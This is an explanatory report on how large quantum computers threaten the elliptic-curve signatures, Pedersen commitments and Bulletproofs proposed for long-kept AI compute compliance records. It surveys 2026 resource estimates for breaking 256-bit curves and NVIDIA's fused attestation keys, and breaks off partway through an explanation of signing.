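# How quantum computers affect elliptic-curve signatures, Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs in long-kept records of AI compute

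## What a compute compliance record contains and how long it must hold

A compute compliance record is stored evidence that the computing done on a fleet of AI chips complied with a rule. The rule might cap the computing a company does in a quarter or require a licence for training runs above a certain size. Researchers have proposed that accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in AI data centres, should measure their own use and sign the result, so that a regulator or a foreign government need not rely on the owner's word. Owners, however, do not want to publish how busy their machines were each day. With cryptography, the record can hold the daily figures in sealed form, and the owner can prove that they add up to less than the limit without revealing any of them.

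The usual tools for this are elliptic-curve signatures, Pedersen commitments and Bulletproofs, which all rely on the discrete logarithm problem. Someone picks a secret exponent x, computes h = g^x from a public number g, and publishes h. The problem is to find x from g and h. In arithmetic modulo 23, with g = 5 and h = 8, a few trials give x = 6. Cryptographers use groups of points on an elliptic curve, typically with about 2^256 members, and no ordinary computer can find x in groups that large. A large enough quantum computer could, but nobody has built one yet. Accelerators run for years and their records may matter for longer, so people may still be relying on a record made now when such a machine exists.

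### From a counter to a proof

The record begins with a count of the work accelerators do. Accelerators already have performance counters that tally arithmetic operations and data movement for debugging, but the user can reset them. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) call for secure meters that the user cannot reset, and for monotonic counters, which only go up and keep their value when the power goes off. Because flash memory is slow and wears out with frequent writing, they suggest saving the count perhaps once an hour, with a capacitor holding enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails.

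At the end of each day the accelerator commits to its count. A commitment is a published value that fixes a number without revealing it. The accelerator makes it by combining the count with a fresh random value. These two numbers are called the opening. Whoever holds them can later show what the commitment contains, and anyone can check that they match it. Without the random value, a rival could easily find the count, because a whole number of hours in a day has only 25 possible values (0 to 24) and the rival could commit to each one and see which matched.

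*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a paper on the cryptographic certification of AI models, gives the standard definitions of the two properties a commitment needs. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the number inside, and binding if nobody can feasibly open it to two different numbers. Feasibility depends on the computers available, so a commitment that is binding in one decade may not be in the next. A Pedersen commitment hides its number perfectly, no matter how powerful the computer, but it is binding only while nobody knows a particular discrete logarithm.

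Next, the accelerator signs the commitment with a private key that stays inside the chip (manufacturers already fuse such keys into some accelerators). In the design that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the verifier receives the matching public key before measurement starts and uses it to confirm that a measurement came from a particular device. The signature establishes only the measurement's origin. If someone has corrupted the meter, the security module will still produce a valid signature for the false figure.

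The accelerator also gives the opening to its owner, who must then make a claim about the total. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) separates hash-based commitments, which arrange the data in a tree of hashes, from elliptic-curve commitments, which compute a weighted sum of curve points. The choice matters here because elliptic-curve commitments, being sums, are additively homomorphic. Anyone can combine many Pedersen commitments into a single commitment to the sum of their contents. The verifier can therefore compute a commitment to the fleet's total use from the published commitments alone, without learning the use of any accelerator on any day.

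The owner then shows that this total lies below the limit with a range proof, which proves that a committed number lies in a stated interval. A Bulletproof is a short range proof built on Pedersen commitments. It must be sound, meaning that nobody can prove a false statement, and zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. *ZKBoost* (2026), which applies zero-knowledge proofs to the training of machine-learning models, uses a stronger form of soundness, in which the verifier accepts only if the prover possesses a secret that fits the claim. The commitment ties that secret to one value, so if the commitment no longer binds, the proof gives very little evidence about the number originally committed.

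The verifier stores the commitments, the signatures, the public keys and the range proofs. The owner stores the openings.

### What the proposals want and what exists

Such a system is only a proposal, and nobody has deployed one. The literature on hardware-enabled verification is mostly about what the evidence should establish once the hardware is in place.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, calls for evidence that a known data centre did the declared work as its owner described it and that the same machines ran no other large workloads. The signed certificates therefore have to be comprehensive as well as authentic, so that an owner cannot delete an awkward one or decline to make it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that a data centre keep a registry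 of what its chips did, let others check it, and then argue that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. *Part II* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) calls for accurate timekeeping and automated checks, so that developers can make credible claims about past workloads without showing model details to an auditor.

A proof that a total lies under a limit is the most modest of these claims. It does not show what the fleet computed or rule out that the owner has more accelerators in another building. But it discloses almost nothing, which is close to O'Gara and colleagues' recommendation that mechanisms release only narrowly specified data.

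The hardware is not ready yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) notes that on current commercial GPUs, a privileged host (the computer that controls the accelerator) can reset, forge or suppress the counters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 proposed mechanisms for feasibility and puts on-chip metering in the class that still requires research and development. It cites an estimate that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to do this work, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. Ansari observes that the EU, the US and the UK have meanwhile all relied on compute figures that developers report themselves.

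Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested whether a verifier could limit hidden work on NVIDIA A100 accelerators by measuring electricity use instead of reading counters inside the chip. In the worst case, a power trace could not exclude hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can pass 100 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. The bound fell to about 6 per cent only under the heaviest restrictions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. Verifiers therefore need trustworthy counters inside the chip, but Kimpson and colleagues say that the tamper-resistant read paths and attested firmware these counters require do not yet exist.

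### A fleet of 10,000 accelerators

The calculations from here on use one invented example. A company owns 10,000 accelerators and runs them for five years. Each accelerator commits once a day to the number of hours it was in use, and signs the commitment. At the end of every 91-day quarter, the company combines that quarter's commitments and proves that the total is under the limit.

| Quantity | Value |
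|---|---|
| Accelerators | 10,000 |
| Signed commitments over five years | 18.25 million |
| Commitments combined each quarter | 910,000 |
| Greatest possible use in a quarter | 21.84 million accelerator-hours |
| Limit per quarter | 20 million accelerator-hours |
| Quarterly range proofs | 20 |
| Time each record is kept | 20 years |

(Twenty quarters of 91 days make 1,820 days, five short of five years. The example ignores the difference.)

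The limit is about 92 per cent of capacity. A fleet running continuously would exceed it by 1.84 million accelerator-hours, the work of some 840 accelerators over a whole quarter. Kimpson and colleagues list the A100's peak rate for 16-bit arithmetic as 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 20 million accelerator-hours come to about 2.2 × 10^25 operations, a little over twice the threshold of 10^25 at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The comparison is rough because, in practice, training runs well below the peak rate and newer accelerators are faster.

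Because the schedule is fixed, the verifier expects exactly 910,000 commitments a quarter and can see at once if one is missing. This partly provides the comprehensiveness that Baker and colleagues want, but accelerators in large clusters do fail, so the rules would have to specify what an owner files for a dead one. The records are also easy to store, since 18.25 million signed commitments, at a few hundred bytes each, fit on a cheap memory stick.

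### How long the accelerators run

O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a lifetime of around three years. They see this as good for security because each new generation can fix the flaws of the one before, and attackers have to start again. Petrie and Aarne cite a similar figure from the research institute Epoch AI, which says an old generation stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one launches.

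These figures measure how long an accelerator stays competitive at the frontier, but owners keep using accelerators after that. Petrie and Aarne write that AI development past 2030 may happen on hardware from the construction boom of 2025 to 2030. Companies also estimate long service lives for their servers. In their 2025 filings, Alphabet depreciated its servers over six years, Meta depreciated most of its servers over five and a half, and Amazon had cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Depreciation schedules are accountants' estimates and cover servers of every kind, so they are weak evidence about any one chip. But Amin Vahdat, who was in charge of AI infrastructure at Google, said in 2025 that the company's seven- and eight-year-old accelerators were fully in use, and Kimpson and colleagues ran their measurements on A100s, a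 model launched in 2020. Five years of service is a reasonable assumption, though it may be low.

A longer service life matters because an accelerator built with only elliptic-curve signatures in its circuits will keep making them until it is retired. Ansari, drawing on the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, points out that an owner cannot update cryptography built into hardware and has to replace the hardware.

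Obsolescence also protects records much less than it protects chips. An attacker gains nothing by tampering with a scrapped accelerator, but its signatures stay in the record, and people keep checking them against the same public key for as long as the record counts. A new generation of chips doesn't fix this, because a method for computing discrete logarithms on a curve works against every chip that ever used that curve.

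### How long the records have to last

No law yet requires signed compute records, so the closest guide is how long existing rules require similar records to be kept. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, but automatically generated logs for only six months or more. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also calls for keeping model documentation, which includes the compute used in training, for ten years. US export-control regulations require exporters to keep transaction records for five years, while the period under US sanctions rules rose from five years to ten in March 2025. California's SB 53, the frontier-AI law in force since January 2026, lets developers redact the safety documents they publish if they keep the unredacted information for five years.

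Arms control has much longer experience. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than 50 years of international monitoring, much of which consists of inspectors comparing declared accounts of nuclear material with what they find on site. The standard safeguards agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency requires states to keep their accounting and operating records for only five years, but inspectors have sometimes needed much older ones. When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the agency had to work out how much enriched uranium the country had ever made, and its inspectors went through an enrichment plant's operating records from as far back as the 1970s, which nobody had written with that use in mind.

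The periods in these rules range from six months to ten years. The example assumes 20 years, twice the longest of them, because a treaty between rivals could last for decades and disputes under it may depend on what a party did near the beginning. Readers who think ten years is enough can adjust the later numbers to match.

However, Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive training and usage data for only a short time, perhaps days, because stored data can leak. They mean data such as prompts and training sets, which an inspector would need to re-run a workload. A commitment that hides its contents can safely stay in an archive for 20 years. The openings are more sensitive because together they show how heavily a company used its machines each day, so an owner might prefer to destroy them early.

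### Three dates

How much a quantum computer damages a record depends on the break date, which is the day someone can first compute discrete logarithms on the curves the record uses. That date matters relative to three others: when the accelerator makes the record, when a verifier first checks it, and when anyone last relies on it. In the example, the verifier first checks the record at most about a quarter after it is made, while the last reliance comes 20 years later. If the fleet started up in January 2030, it would make its last commitment at the end of 2034, and someone could still cite it at the end of 2054.

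Suppose the break date falls in the twelfth year. A verifier that checked a range proof in the third year and kept its notes still knows that the total was under the limit, because nobody could have forged the proof at the time. But it can no longer get reliable answers to new questions. To check whether the fleet stood idle during an agreed pause, for example, it would ask the owner to open the commitments for those days, and the owner could now open them to any count. A court or successor agency that receives the file in the fifteenth year is worse off, because anyone with the right machine might have produced the signatures and proofs the week before, and it has only the verifier's word for their age.

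A record that nobody has checked by the break date has almost no value as cryptographic evidence, which is a reason not to let records pile up until a suspicion arises. Baker and colleagues consider checks every few days or every few months, and estimate that the cost rises roughly in proportion to the frequency. An agreement that checks less often to save money leaves more records unchecked at the break date.

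### Who gains from a forgery

The most likely forger of a compute record is its author, the owner of the fleet, whereas cryptographers usually assume an attacker who is a stranger and lacks the secrets. O'Gara and colleagues make the same point about hardware: chip security has mostly protected users, but once chips report on their users, the users become potential attackers. The owner knows every count and every random value, since it needs them to prove the total, and it has the accelerators on its own premises. The only secrets it should not be able to obtain are the private keys inside the accelerators and the discrete logarithm on which binding depends. A quantum computer could compute both from public values.

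With those, a company that had run its machines at full capacity throughout the pause could open each day's commitment to zero. Other parties have less to gain, but a rival state that can forge signatures could fabricate a day of heavy use and accuse the owner of hiding it. An owner facing a true accusation could claim that a rival forged the signatures, which would be hard to refute after the break date.

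Unlike physical tampering, these forgeries leave no evidence for an inspector to find, which should worry a verifier. Ansari, Petrie and Aarne all accept that verification hardware need only be tamper-evident, meaning that an owner may be able to break into an accelerator but an inspector will later see that it happened. A false opening, however, passes the same check as a true one. The break date may also go unnoticed, because whoever can first break the cryptography has a strong reason to keep it secret.

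It is also quite possible that the owner will be the first to have a quantum computer that can break the record's cryptography. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all develop AI models, run very large fleets of accelerators and have their own quantum-computing programmes. Scher and Thiergart consider well-resourced states the main threat to an agreement on AI, and Baker and colleagues allow for the possibility that a government directs chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users all to collude. The United States and China, the two countries most often named as parties to such an agreement, both fund research on quantum computers.

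## Google's 2026 estimate for breaking a 256-bit curve

In March 2026, Google published a new estimate of the quantum computer needed to break a 256-bit elliptic curve. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a machine with fewer than 500,000 qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) could find a private key in about 20 minutes. The previous estimate was about 9 million qubits. Nobody has built a machine of either size, but other groups have since published designs for other kinds of hardware that need far fewer qubits. The estimated size of the machine an attacker needs has been falling fast, but this work doesn't establish when the curve will be broken.

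### How Shor's algorithm finds the exponent

The attacker knows g and h = g^x and wants x. On an ordinary computer, the best known methods go back to work by John Pollard in the 1970s. They compute many products of the form g^a h^b until two different pairs of exponents give the same result, and then x follows by simple algebra. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) gives the number of steps as roughly the square root of the group's size, or about 2^128 for a 256-bit curve. Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo (2025), in *Brace for impact*, cite a team that solved a 112-bit problem on game consoles. That takes about 2^56 steps, so a 256-bit problem takes about 2^72 times as many.

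Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm uses the same coincidences but doesn't have to find them by chance. In the earlier toy example, g = 5, h = 8 and the arithmetic is modulo 23. The value of 5^x repeats each time x rises by 22, and because 8 = 5^6, the product 5^a × 8^b equals 5^(a + 6b). The pairs (6, 0), (0, 1), (16, 2) and (10, 3) all give 8. To keep the product the same, a has to fall by 6 each time b rises by one, wrapping round at 22. The secret exponent, 6, is therefore the step in a repeating pattern, and quantum computers are very good at measuring such steps.

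1. The computer puts two registers into a superposition of all pairs (a, b). In a superposition, every pair is present with a numerical weight called an amplitude.
2. It computes g^a h^b into a third register, for all the pairs in one pass. Reading the registers now would give one random pair and its product, which the attacker could have worked out on a laptop.
3. It applies a quantum Fourier transform to the two exponent registers. This turns the pairs (a, b) into new pairs (c, d), in such a way that the amplitudes add up for some values of (c, d) and cancel for the rest.
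4. It measures the registers and gets one of the surviving pairs, for which d = xc modulo the size of the group.
5. An ordinary computer divides d by c to get x, and checks the answer by computing g^x.

The pairs that share a product all have the form (s − xb, b) for some fixed s. If the group has N elements and ω = e^(2πi/N), the amplitude of (c, d) is proportional to the sum of ω^(b(d − xc)) over all b, apart from a factor that does not affect the odds. When d = xc modulo N, every term equals 1 and the sum is large. Otherwise the terms are spread evenly around a circle and cancel to zero. In the toy example, the computer might return c = 7 and d = 20. Then x must be 6, because 7 × 6 = 42, which leaves a remainder of 20 when divided by 22.

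Real registers hold a power of two rather than exactly N values, so the outcomes are approximate and some runs fail. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write a machine-checked proof that the algorithm recovers a key on P-256, a curve standardised by the US standards institute NIST, with a probability of at least two-thirds on a machine without noise. Their classical recovery step takes seven arithmetic operations.

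Step 2 takes nearly all the work. On an elliptic curve, combining two group elements means adding two points, and each addition includes a division, which is slow. Processing the exponents one bit at a time would require about 500 additions, so designers handle about 16 bits at once by looking up precomputed points in a table. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent design that needs only 28 additions, which account for over 99 per cent of its work.

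### Why Grover's algorithm only dents hash functions

A hash function such as SHA-256 has no repeating pattern for Shor's algorithm to find. That leaves Grover's algorithm, a general search method that finds one item among N in about √N steps. It reduces the work of finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash from 2^256 steps to 2^128. Even at one step every microsecond, a speed that Babbush and colleagues call fantastical, 2^128 steps would take about 10^25 years.

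The paper gives two reasons why Grover's algorithm matters so little in practice. Error correction uses up nearly all of the speed-up, and the search divides badly among machines, so 100 quantum computers finish only ten times sooner than one. Bitcoin mining is a search of this kind. The paper estimates that a quantum miner running at an unrealistically high speed would still be over 400 times slower than one popular mining machine, and that a realistic one would be more than ten orders of magnitude slower still. A longer hash would give further protection against such a search.

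### Logical qubits, physical qubits and Toffoli gates

A physical qubit is a single device, such as a superconducting circuit or a trapped atom. Good ones make an error about once in a thousand operations. A logical qubit is a reliable qubit built from many physical ones, which the machine measures repeatedly to find and correct errors. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two other bits are both 1. Circuits can do any ordinary arithmetic with Toffoli gates, but on an error-corrected machine each one uses up specially prepared "magic states", so it takes far more resources than most other gates. The number of logical qubits roughly determines how big the machine must be, and the number of Toffoli gates roughly determines how long it must run.

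Guang and colleagues multiply the number of logical qubits by the number of Toffoli gates and call the result the volume of a run. An error in any logical qubit at any step can spoil the answer, so the error rate per logical qubit and Toffoli gate has to stay well below one divided by the volume. Google's circuits have a volume of about 10^11, so the machine needs an error rate well below one in 100 billion. Its physical parts fail once in a thousand tries, which is why each logical qubit takes hundreds of physical ones.

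### The estimate itself

Babbush and colleagues have two circuits for breaking secp256k1, the curve behind Bitcoin's signatures. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They withheld the circuits to avoid helping attackers, but published a zero-knowledge proof that they had them. By June, Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, had published an open design with about 1.5 per cent more qubits and 6.5 to 10 per cent fewer Toffoli gates, so readers no longer have to rely on Google for the logical figures.

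Babbush and colleagues assume superconducting qubits in a flat grid, each connected to four neighbours, with one error per thousand operations. They correct errors with the surface code, which is well understood and suits such grids, and store idle logical qubits in a denser version of it. The machine needs fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, or about 400 for each logical qubit in the smaller circuit. Babbush and colleagues also assume that the control electronics take 10 microseconds to react to a measurement, then add 50 per cent to get 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. At that rate, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes and 90 million take about 23.

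Half of the computation depends only on g, so an attacker can do it in advance and finish 9 to 12 minutes after seeing a public key. This speed matters to Bitcoin users, whose payments take about ten minutes to settle, but hardly matters for a compute compliance record, whose public keys sit in an archive for 20 years. An attacker could break those keys with a much slower machine, using what Babbush and colleagues call an at-rest attack, a quantum attack on a long-exposed key.

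The figure of 9 million qubits comes from Litinski (2023), *How to compute a 256-bit elliptic curve private key*. That design uses about 200 million Toffoli gates to break a single key. The 50 million in the paper's full title is the number of gates per key when a machine attacks several together. Litinski assumed photonic hardware, so the roughly twentyfold drop in physical qubits reflects a change of machine as well as better circuits. Babbush and colleagues estimate that volume improved about tenfold, which is the fairer comparison.

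The number of logical qubits alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Earlier in 2026, a French team had reduced the count to about 1,100, slightly fewer than Google's, but Guang and colleagues estimate that this design needs 22 runs of about 540 billion Toffoli gates each. At 15 microseconds per gate, the runs would take more than five years in total.

### Why a larger curve buys little time

The obvious response is to use a longer key. Babbush and colleagues estimate that an attack needs about 4.5 logical qubits per bit of the curve, and the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of bits. The table applies these two rules to their estimate of 18 to 23 minutes and also shows how much computation a classical attack would take.

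| Curve size | Logical qubits | Quantum running time | Classical steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 1,150 | 18 to 23 minutes | 2^128 |
| 384 bits | 1,730 | 1 to 1.3 hours | 2^192 |
| 521 bits | 2,340 | 2.5 to 3.2 hours | 2^260 |
| 1024 bits | 4,610 | 19 to 25 hours | 2^512 |

Moving from a 256-bit to a 384-bit curve makes a classical attack 2^64 times harder, but a quantum attack takes only about 3.4 times as long, on a machine 1.5 times as large. Babbush and colleagues expect the first machines that can break 256-bit curves to also break a 381-bit curve used in Ethereum. They think breaking a 521-bit curve, the strongest that web encryption supports, may need only a slightly larger machine.

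They are less sure about 1024 bits. An engineering barrier might hold machines at around 1,500 logical qubits for years, and a very large curve would protect records for that long. But several kinds of hardware are advancing at once, so they think it safer to assume that the 1024-bit curve would be broken soon after the 256-bit one. For records that have to last 20 years, delaying the break by a year or two helps little.

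### Atoms, ions and cat qubits

Google's grid needs many physical qubits because each one interacts only with its neighbours. Lasers can move neutral atoms around, so they do not have this restriction. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) use this flexibility to store logical qubits in far fewer physical ones. One of their codes stores 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 atoms. To run Google's circuits on P-256, they would need 11,961 atoms and about 264 days, or about 26,000 atoms and 10 days. They assume that one round of error checks takes a millisecond, which is a thousand times longer than on a superconducting chip but still faster than recent experiments, which took several milliseconds. The design also requires an error rate slightly below one in a thousand. The 10-day figure is less certain than the 264-day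 one because it depends on running up to 130 Toffoli gates in parallel, using codes that the team had not yet published.

IonQ, an American company that builds computers from trapped ions, published its own blueprint in September 2026. The machine would break secp256k1 with 19,397 physical qubits in 25.7 days per attempt, using 1,457 logical qubits and 39 million Toffoli gates. IonQ says it compiled every operation down to the error-correction steps its machine would run, which makes this the most detailed of the estimates. Guang and colleagues report the IonQ team's success rate per attempt as 86 per cent by a heuristic argument and at least 55 per cent by a rigorous one. At the heuristic rate, at least one of three attempts would succeed 99.7 per cent of the time, and all three would take 77 days.

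The French company Alice & Bob works on cat qubits, superconducting circuits that suppress one of the two main kinds of error (bit flips) and leave mostly the other (phase flips) to correct. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by its researchers Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), estimates that breaking secp256k1 would take 29,588 cat qubits and 61.8 minutes. They call this a rough upper bound because it reuses parts they designed for breaking RSA, an older kind of public-key cryptography. A 2023 estimate for the same kind of qubit was 126,133 qubits and nine hours.

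The weak point is the assumptions about hardware. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that each round of error checks takes a microsecond, that phase flips have a probability of one in 2,000, and that bit flips never happen. For their main computation, which breaks a 2048-bit RSA key, a qubit would have to go about 100 years without a bit flip. A much smaller test problem would require two months, which is still far longer than anything measured so far. If bit flips came about once an hour, the RSA machine would need about 45,000 qubits instead of 23,000.

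| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time for one key | Time for 10,000 keys on one machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Babbush and colleagues | Superconducting grid | Under 500,000 | 18 to 23 minutes | 125 to 160 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues | Cat qubits | 29,588 | 62 minutes | 14 months |
| Cain and colleagues, faster design | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days | 270 years |
| IonQ | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt | 700 years |
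| Cain and colleagues, smaller design | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 264 days | 7,200 years |

The last column multiplies the single-key figure by 10,000, assuming each accelerator in the example fleet has its own key. A slow machine can forge the signatures of a few accelerators but not of the whole fleet, so for signatures it matters which kind of hardware matures first. This matters much less for Pedersen commitments, because a single computation on the shared generators (an on-setup attack) reveals a secret that can be used against every commitment in the system.

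### The circuits keep getting smaller

By the summer, Google's circuits were no longer the best. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest in which more than 100 people and their AI agents tried to improve the point-addition circuit for secp256k1. A program checked each entry, and the score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July, contestants had cut the score by 86 per cent from the starting point, to just under half of Google's figure. A later entry needed 813 qubits. In October, Ivezic (2026) examined one with 893 qubits that stays within Google's limit on Toffoli gates, in *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound*.

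These results should be discounted somewhat because they cover one point addition, not a complete run, and because the contest supplies one of the two points as ordinary data, whereas Shor's algorithm has to select it in superposition. When Long and colleagues adapted their best July circuit to do this, it grew from 1.30 to 1.68 million Toffoli gates but needed only 11 more qubits. Ivezic also tests a claim that the 893-qubit circuit makes the physical machine 25 per cent smaller. That figure is the saving in logical qubits relative to Google's 1,200. The physical saving would match it only if every part of the machine shrank in proportion, but the size of the area that prepares magic states depends on how fast the machine has to run Toffoli gates.

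*Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that needs only 835 logical qubits for a complete run. Guang and colleagues estimate that this design would use about 2 billion Toffoli gates, which would take some eight hours at Google's pace. Their own paper, from November, aims to shorten the time the machine must run without an error. It splits the job into 102 runs of 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates, and combines the results on an ordinary computer. At Google's pace, each run would last about three minutes and the whole job about five hours. The largest run has about a quarter of the volume of IonQ's, so a machine with a somewhat higher error rate could complete it, but the job takes almost nine times as much work in total.

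Much of this applies only to secp256k1. Guang and colleagues use six symmetries special to that curve, and several contest circuits exploit the convenient form of its prime. A compute compliance record might well use P-256 or another standard curve. Babbush and colleagues expect many 256-bit curves to take about the same resources to break, to within an order of magnitude, so the difference is too small to base a policy on.

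AI agents had a large part in these improvements. In the November paper, they carried out the search and built the circuits under the researchers' direction. Classical attacks have not improved comparably. In October 2026, *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* still listed Pollard-type methods as the best known. Victor Shoup and Ueli Maurer showed that a classical algorithm cannot do substantially better if it treats the group as a black box, but their results don't rule out a faster method that exploits the structure of a particular curve. Such a method would be worse for these records than a quantum computer, because anybody could run it.

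### How far off the machines are

Existing machines are much smaller than an attack would require. Google's Willow chip, announced in 2024, has 105 qubits, and the design by Babbush and colleagues needs nearly 5,000 times as many. *Resource Estimation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Programs* (2026) cites a trapped-ion computer with 98. Neutral-atom machines are closer to the size they would need. Cain and colleagues report error-corrected operations on up to about 500 atoms and, in a separate experiment, an array that held 6,100 atoms without computing anything. An attack would still require combining the two in one apparatus and keeping it running for days or months.

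People have broken only very small keys on quantum hardware. In 2025, Steve Tippeconnic reported recovering a six-bit elliptic-curve key on a 133-qubit IBM machine. A six-bit key has at most 64 possible values, so anyone could find it by trying them all.

Large chips contain some defective qubits, which raise the total number needed. The surface code has to route its checks around each defective qubit, which weakens the protection. A larger patch of qubits can make up for this, but the number of qubits in a patch grows with the square of its width. If a patch had to be 29 qubits wide instead of 25, it would use about 35 per cent more qubits, or some 170,000 extra across a machine of 500,000.

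These estimates came from Google, IonQ, Alice & Bob and Oratomic (the company behind the neutral-atom paper). All four build quantum computers, and IonQ also sells protection against them, so they have a commercial interest in low estimates. But outsiders can check the logical circuits, and independent groups have matched or improved on them. The hardware assumptions are more doubtful, especially the assumption that error rates achieved on hundreds of qubits will hold on tens or hundreds of thousands.

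### Forecasts and official dates

IonQ says it is on track to build a machine with 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and expects one on the scale of its blueprint around 2028. Company roadmaps often slip. Under explicit assumptions about hardware and error correction, Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo estimate that a 256-bit curve will first be broken between 2027 and 2033. The 32 specialists surveyed by the Global Risk Institute in 2024 were more cautious. On average, they gave a 19 to 34 per cent chance that a machine able to break 2048-bit RSA within a day would exist in ten years. That survey predates all of the 2026 estimates, and a 256-bit curve is an easier target than 2048-bit RSA, so the same people would probably give higher odds for curves today.

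Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo also propose a series of test problems of increasing size, from 6 bits to 256, so that the public could follow progress. Babbush and colleagues doubt that the series would give much warning. They think progress comes in jumps as engineers overcome particular obstacles, and a team that had overcome all of them before breaking a 32-bit key might break a 256-bit key soon afterwards. They also expect research groups to publish less as they get closer.

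Governments have set dates without waiting for a forecast. The White House's June 2026 executive order on quantum security calls for quantum-resistant signatures on priority federal systems by the end of 2031. NIST's draft report IR 8547, from November 2024, proposes to deprecate public-key algorithms at the 112-bit security level after 2030 and disallow all quantum-vulnerable ones after 2035. A 256-bit curve offers 128-bit security, so only the second of these two dates applies to it. Long and colleagues still cited the report as an initial public draft in September 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also set 2035 as the end date for its migration.

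If the example fleet starts up in January 2030, the American deadline for signatures falls at the end of the fleet's second year. The order does not apply to a private company's accelerators, but a verifier would find it awkward to accept signatures that the government no longer considered safe for its own systems. NIST's cut-off would come a year after the fleet's last commitment, and neither date protects signatures already in the archive.

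## The signing key fused into an NVIDIA accelerator

NVIDIA already puts a private signing key into its data-centre accelerators. On the H100, launched in 2022, it is an elliptic-curve key, so anyone who breaks it with a quantum computer can sign new readings and backdate them. Post-quantum replacements exist and would need little extra storage or chip area in the example fleet. Accelerators already sold with only an elliptic-curve key are harder to fix, because someone has to give them a new key before the break date and be able to prove later that they did so in time.

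### How an H100 proves its identity

NVIDIA burns the private signing key into fuses, tiny links on the chip that nobody can reset. The company white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes it as a 384-bit elliptic-curve key unique to each device. NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys all other copies of the private key during manufacturing. The calculations below assume that the curve is P-384, NIST's standard curve of that size.

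The key is there for customers who rent accelerators in someone else's data centre and want to know that a chip is genuine before they send it private data. The check is called attestation:

1. The customer's software picks a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and sends it to the accelerator.
2. The accelerator puts the nonce into a report on its firmware and settings. It signs the report with an attestation key, which it derives again at every full reset.
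3. It returns the report with a certificate for the attestation key, signed with the fused identity key.
4. The software follows a chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them.
5. It compares the report with NVIDIA's list of approved values.

*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces the design together from documents, patents and the open part of the driver, because NVIDIA has published few details. It describes a chain of five certificates, for the attestation key, the device, the provisioner that certified the device, the model and the root. The customer's software uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a corrupted driver could supply a false one. The attestation report holds 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration.

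None of this measures how much work the accelerator has done. In confidential mode, the H100 switches off its performance counters so that they cannot leak information about a customer's work. The key and certificates are already in place, but a compute compliance record would also need a protected meter that keeps running in confidential mode and firmware that signs its daily commitments.

Less is publicly known about newer accelerators. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, Blackwell GPUs also have a private signing key that is fused at manufacture and never exposed to software, firmware or the host computer. The article doesn't give the key's type. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes attestation on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, only in general terms. When AMD (2026) launched its MI400 series, it listed secure boot and encrypted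 links between GPUs, but no post-quantum key. ServeTheHome (2026) reported from the Hot Chips conference that AMD supports the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA in a reconfigurable chip, which is not an AI accelerator. It is therefore unclear whether any AI accelerator on sale in 2026 has a post-quantum identity key.

### Signing with an old date

To sign a message with the private key x, an accelerator hashes the message to a number z, picks a fresh random number k and computes the curve point g^k. One coordinate of that point gives a number r. The signature consists of r and s = (z + rx)/k, with division modulo the size of the group. A verifier who knows the public key h = g^x computes g^(z/s) × h^(r/s). This equals g^((z + rx)/s), which is g^k, so its coordinate should match r.

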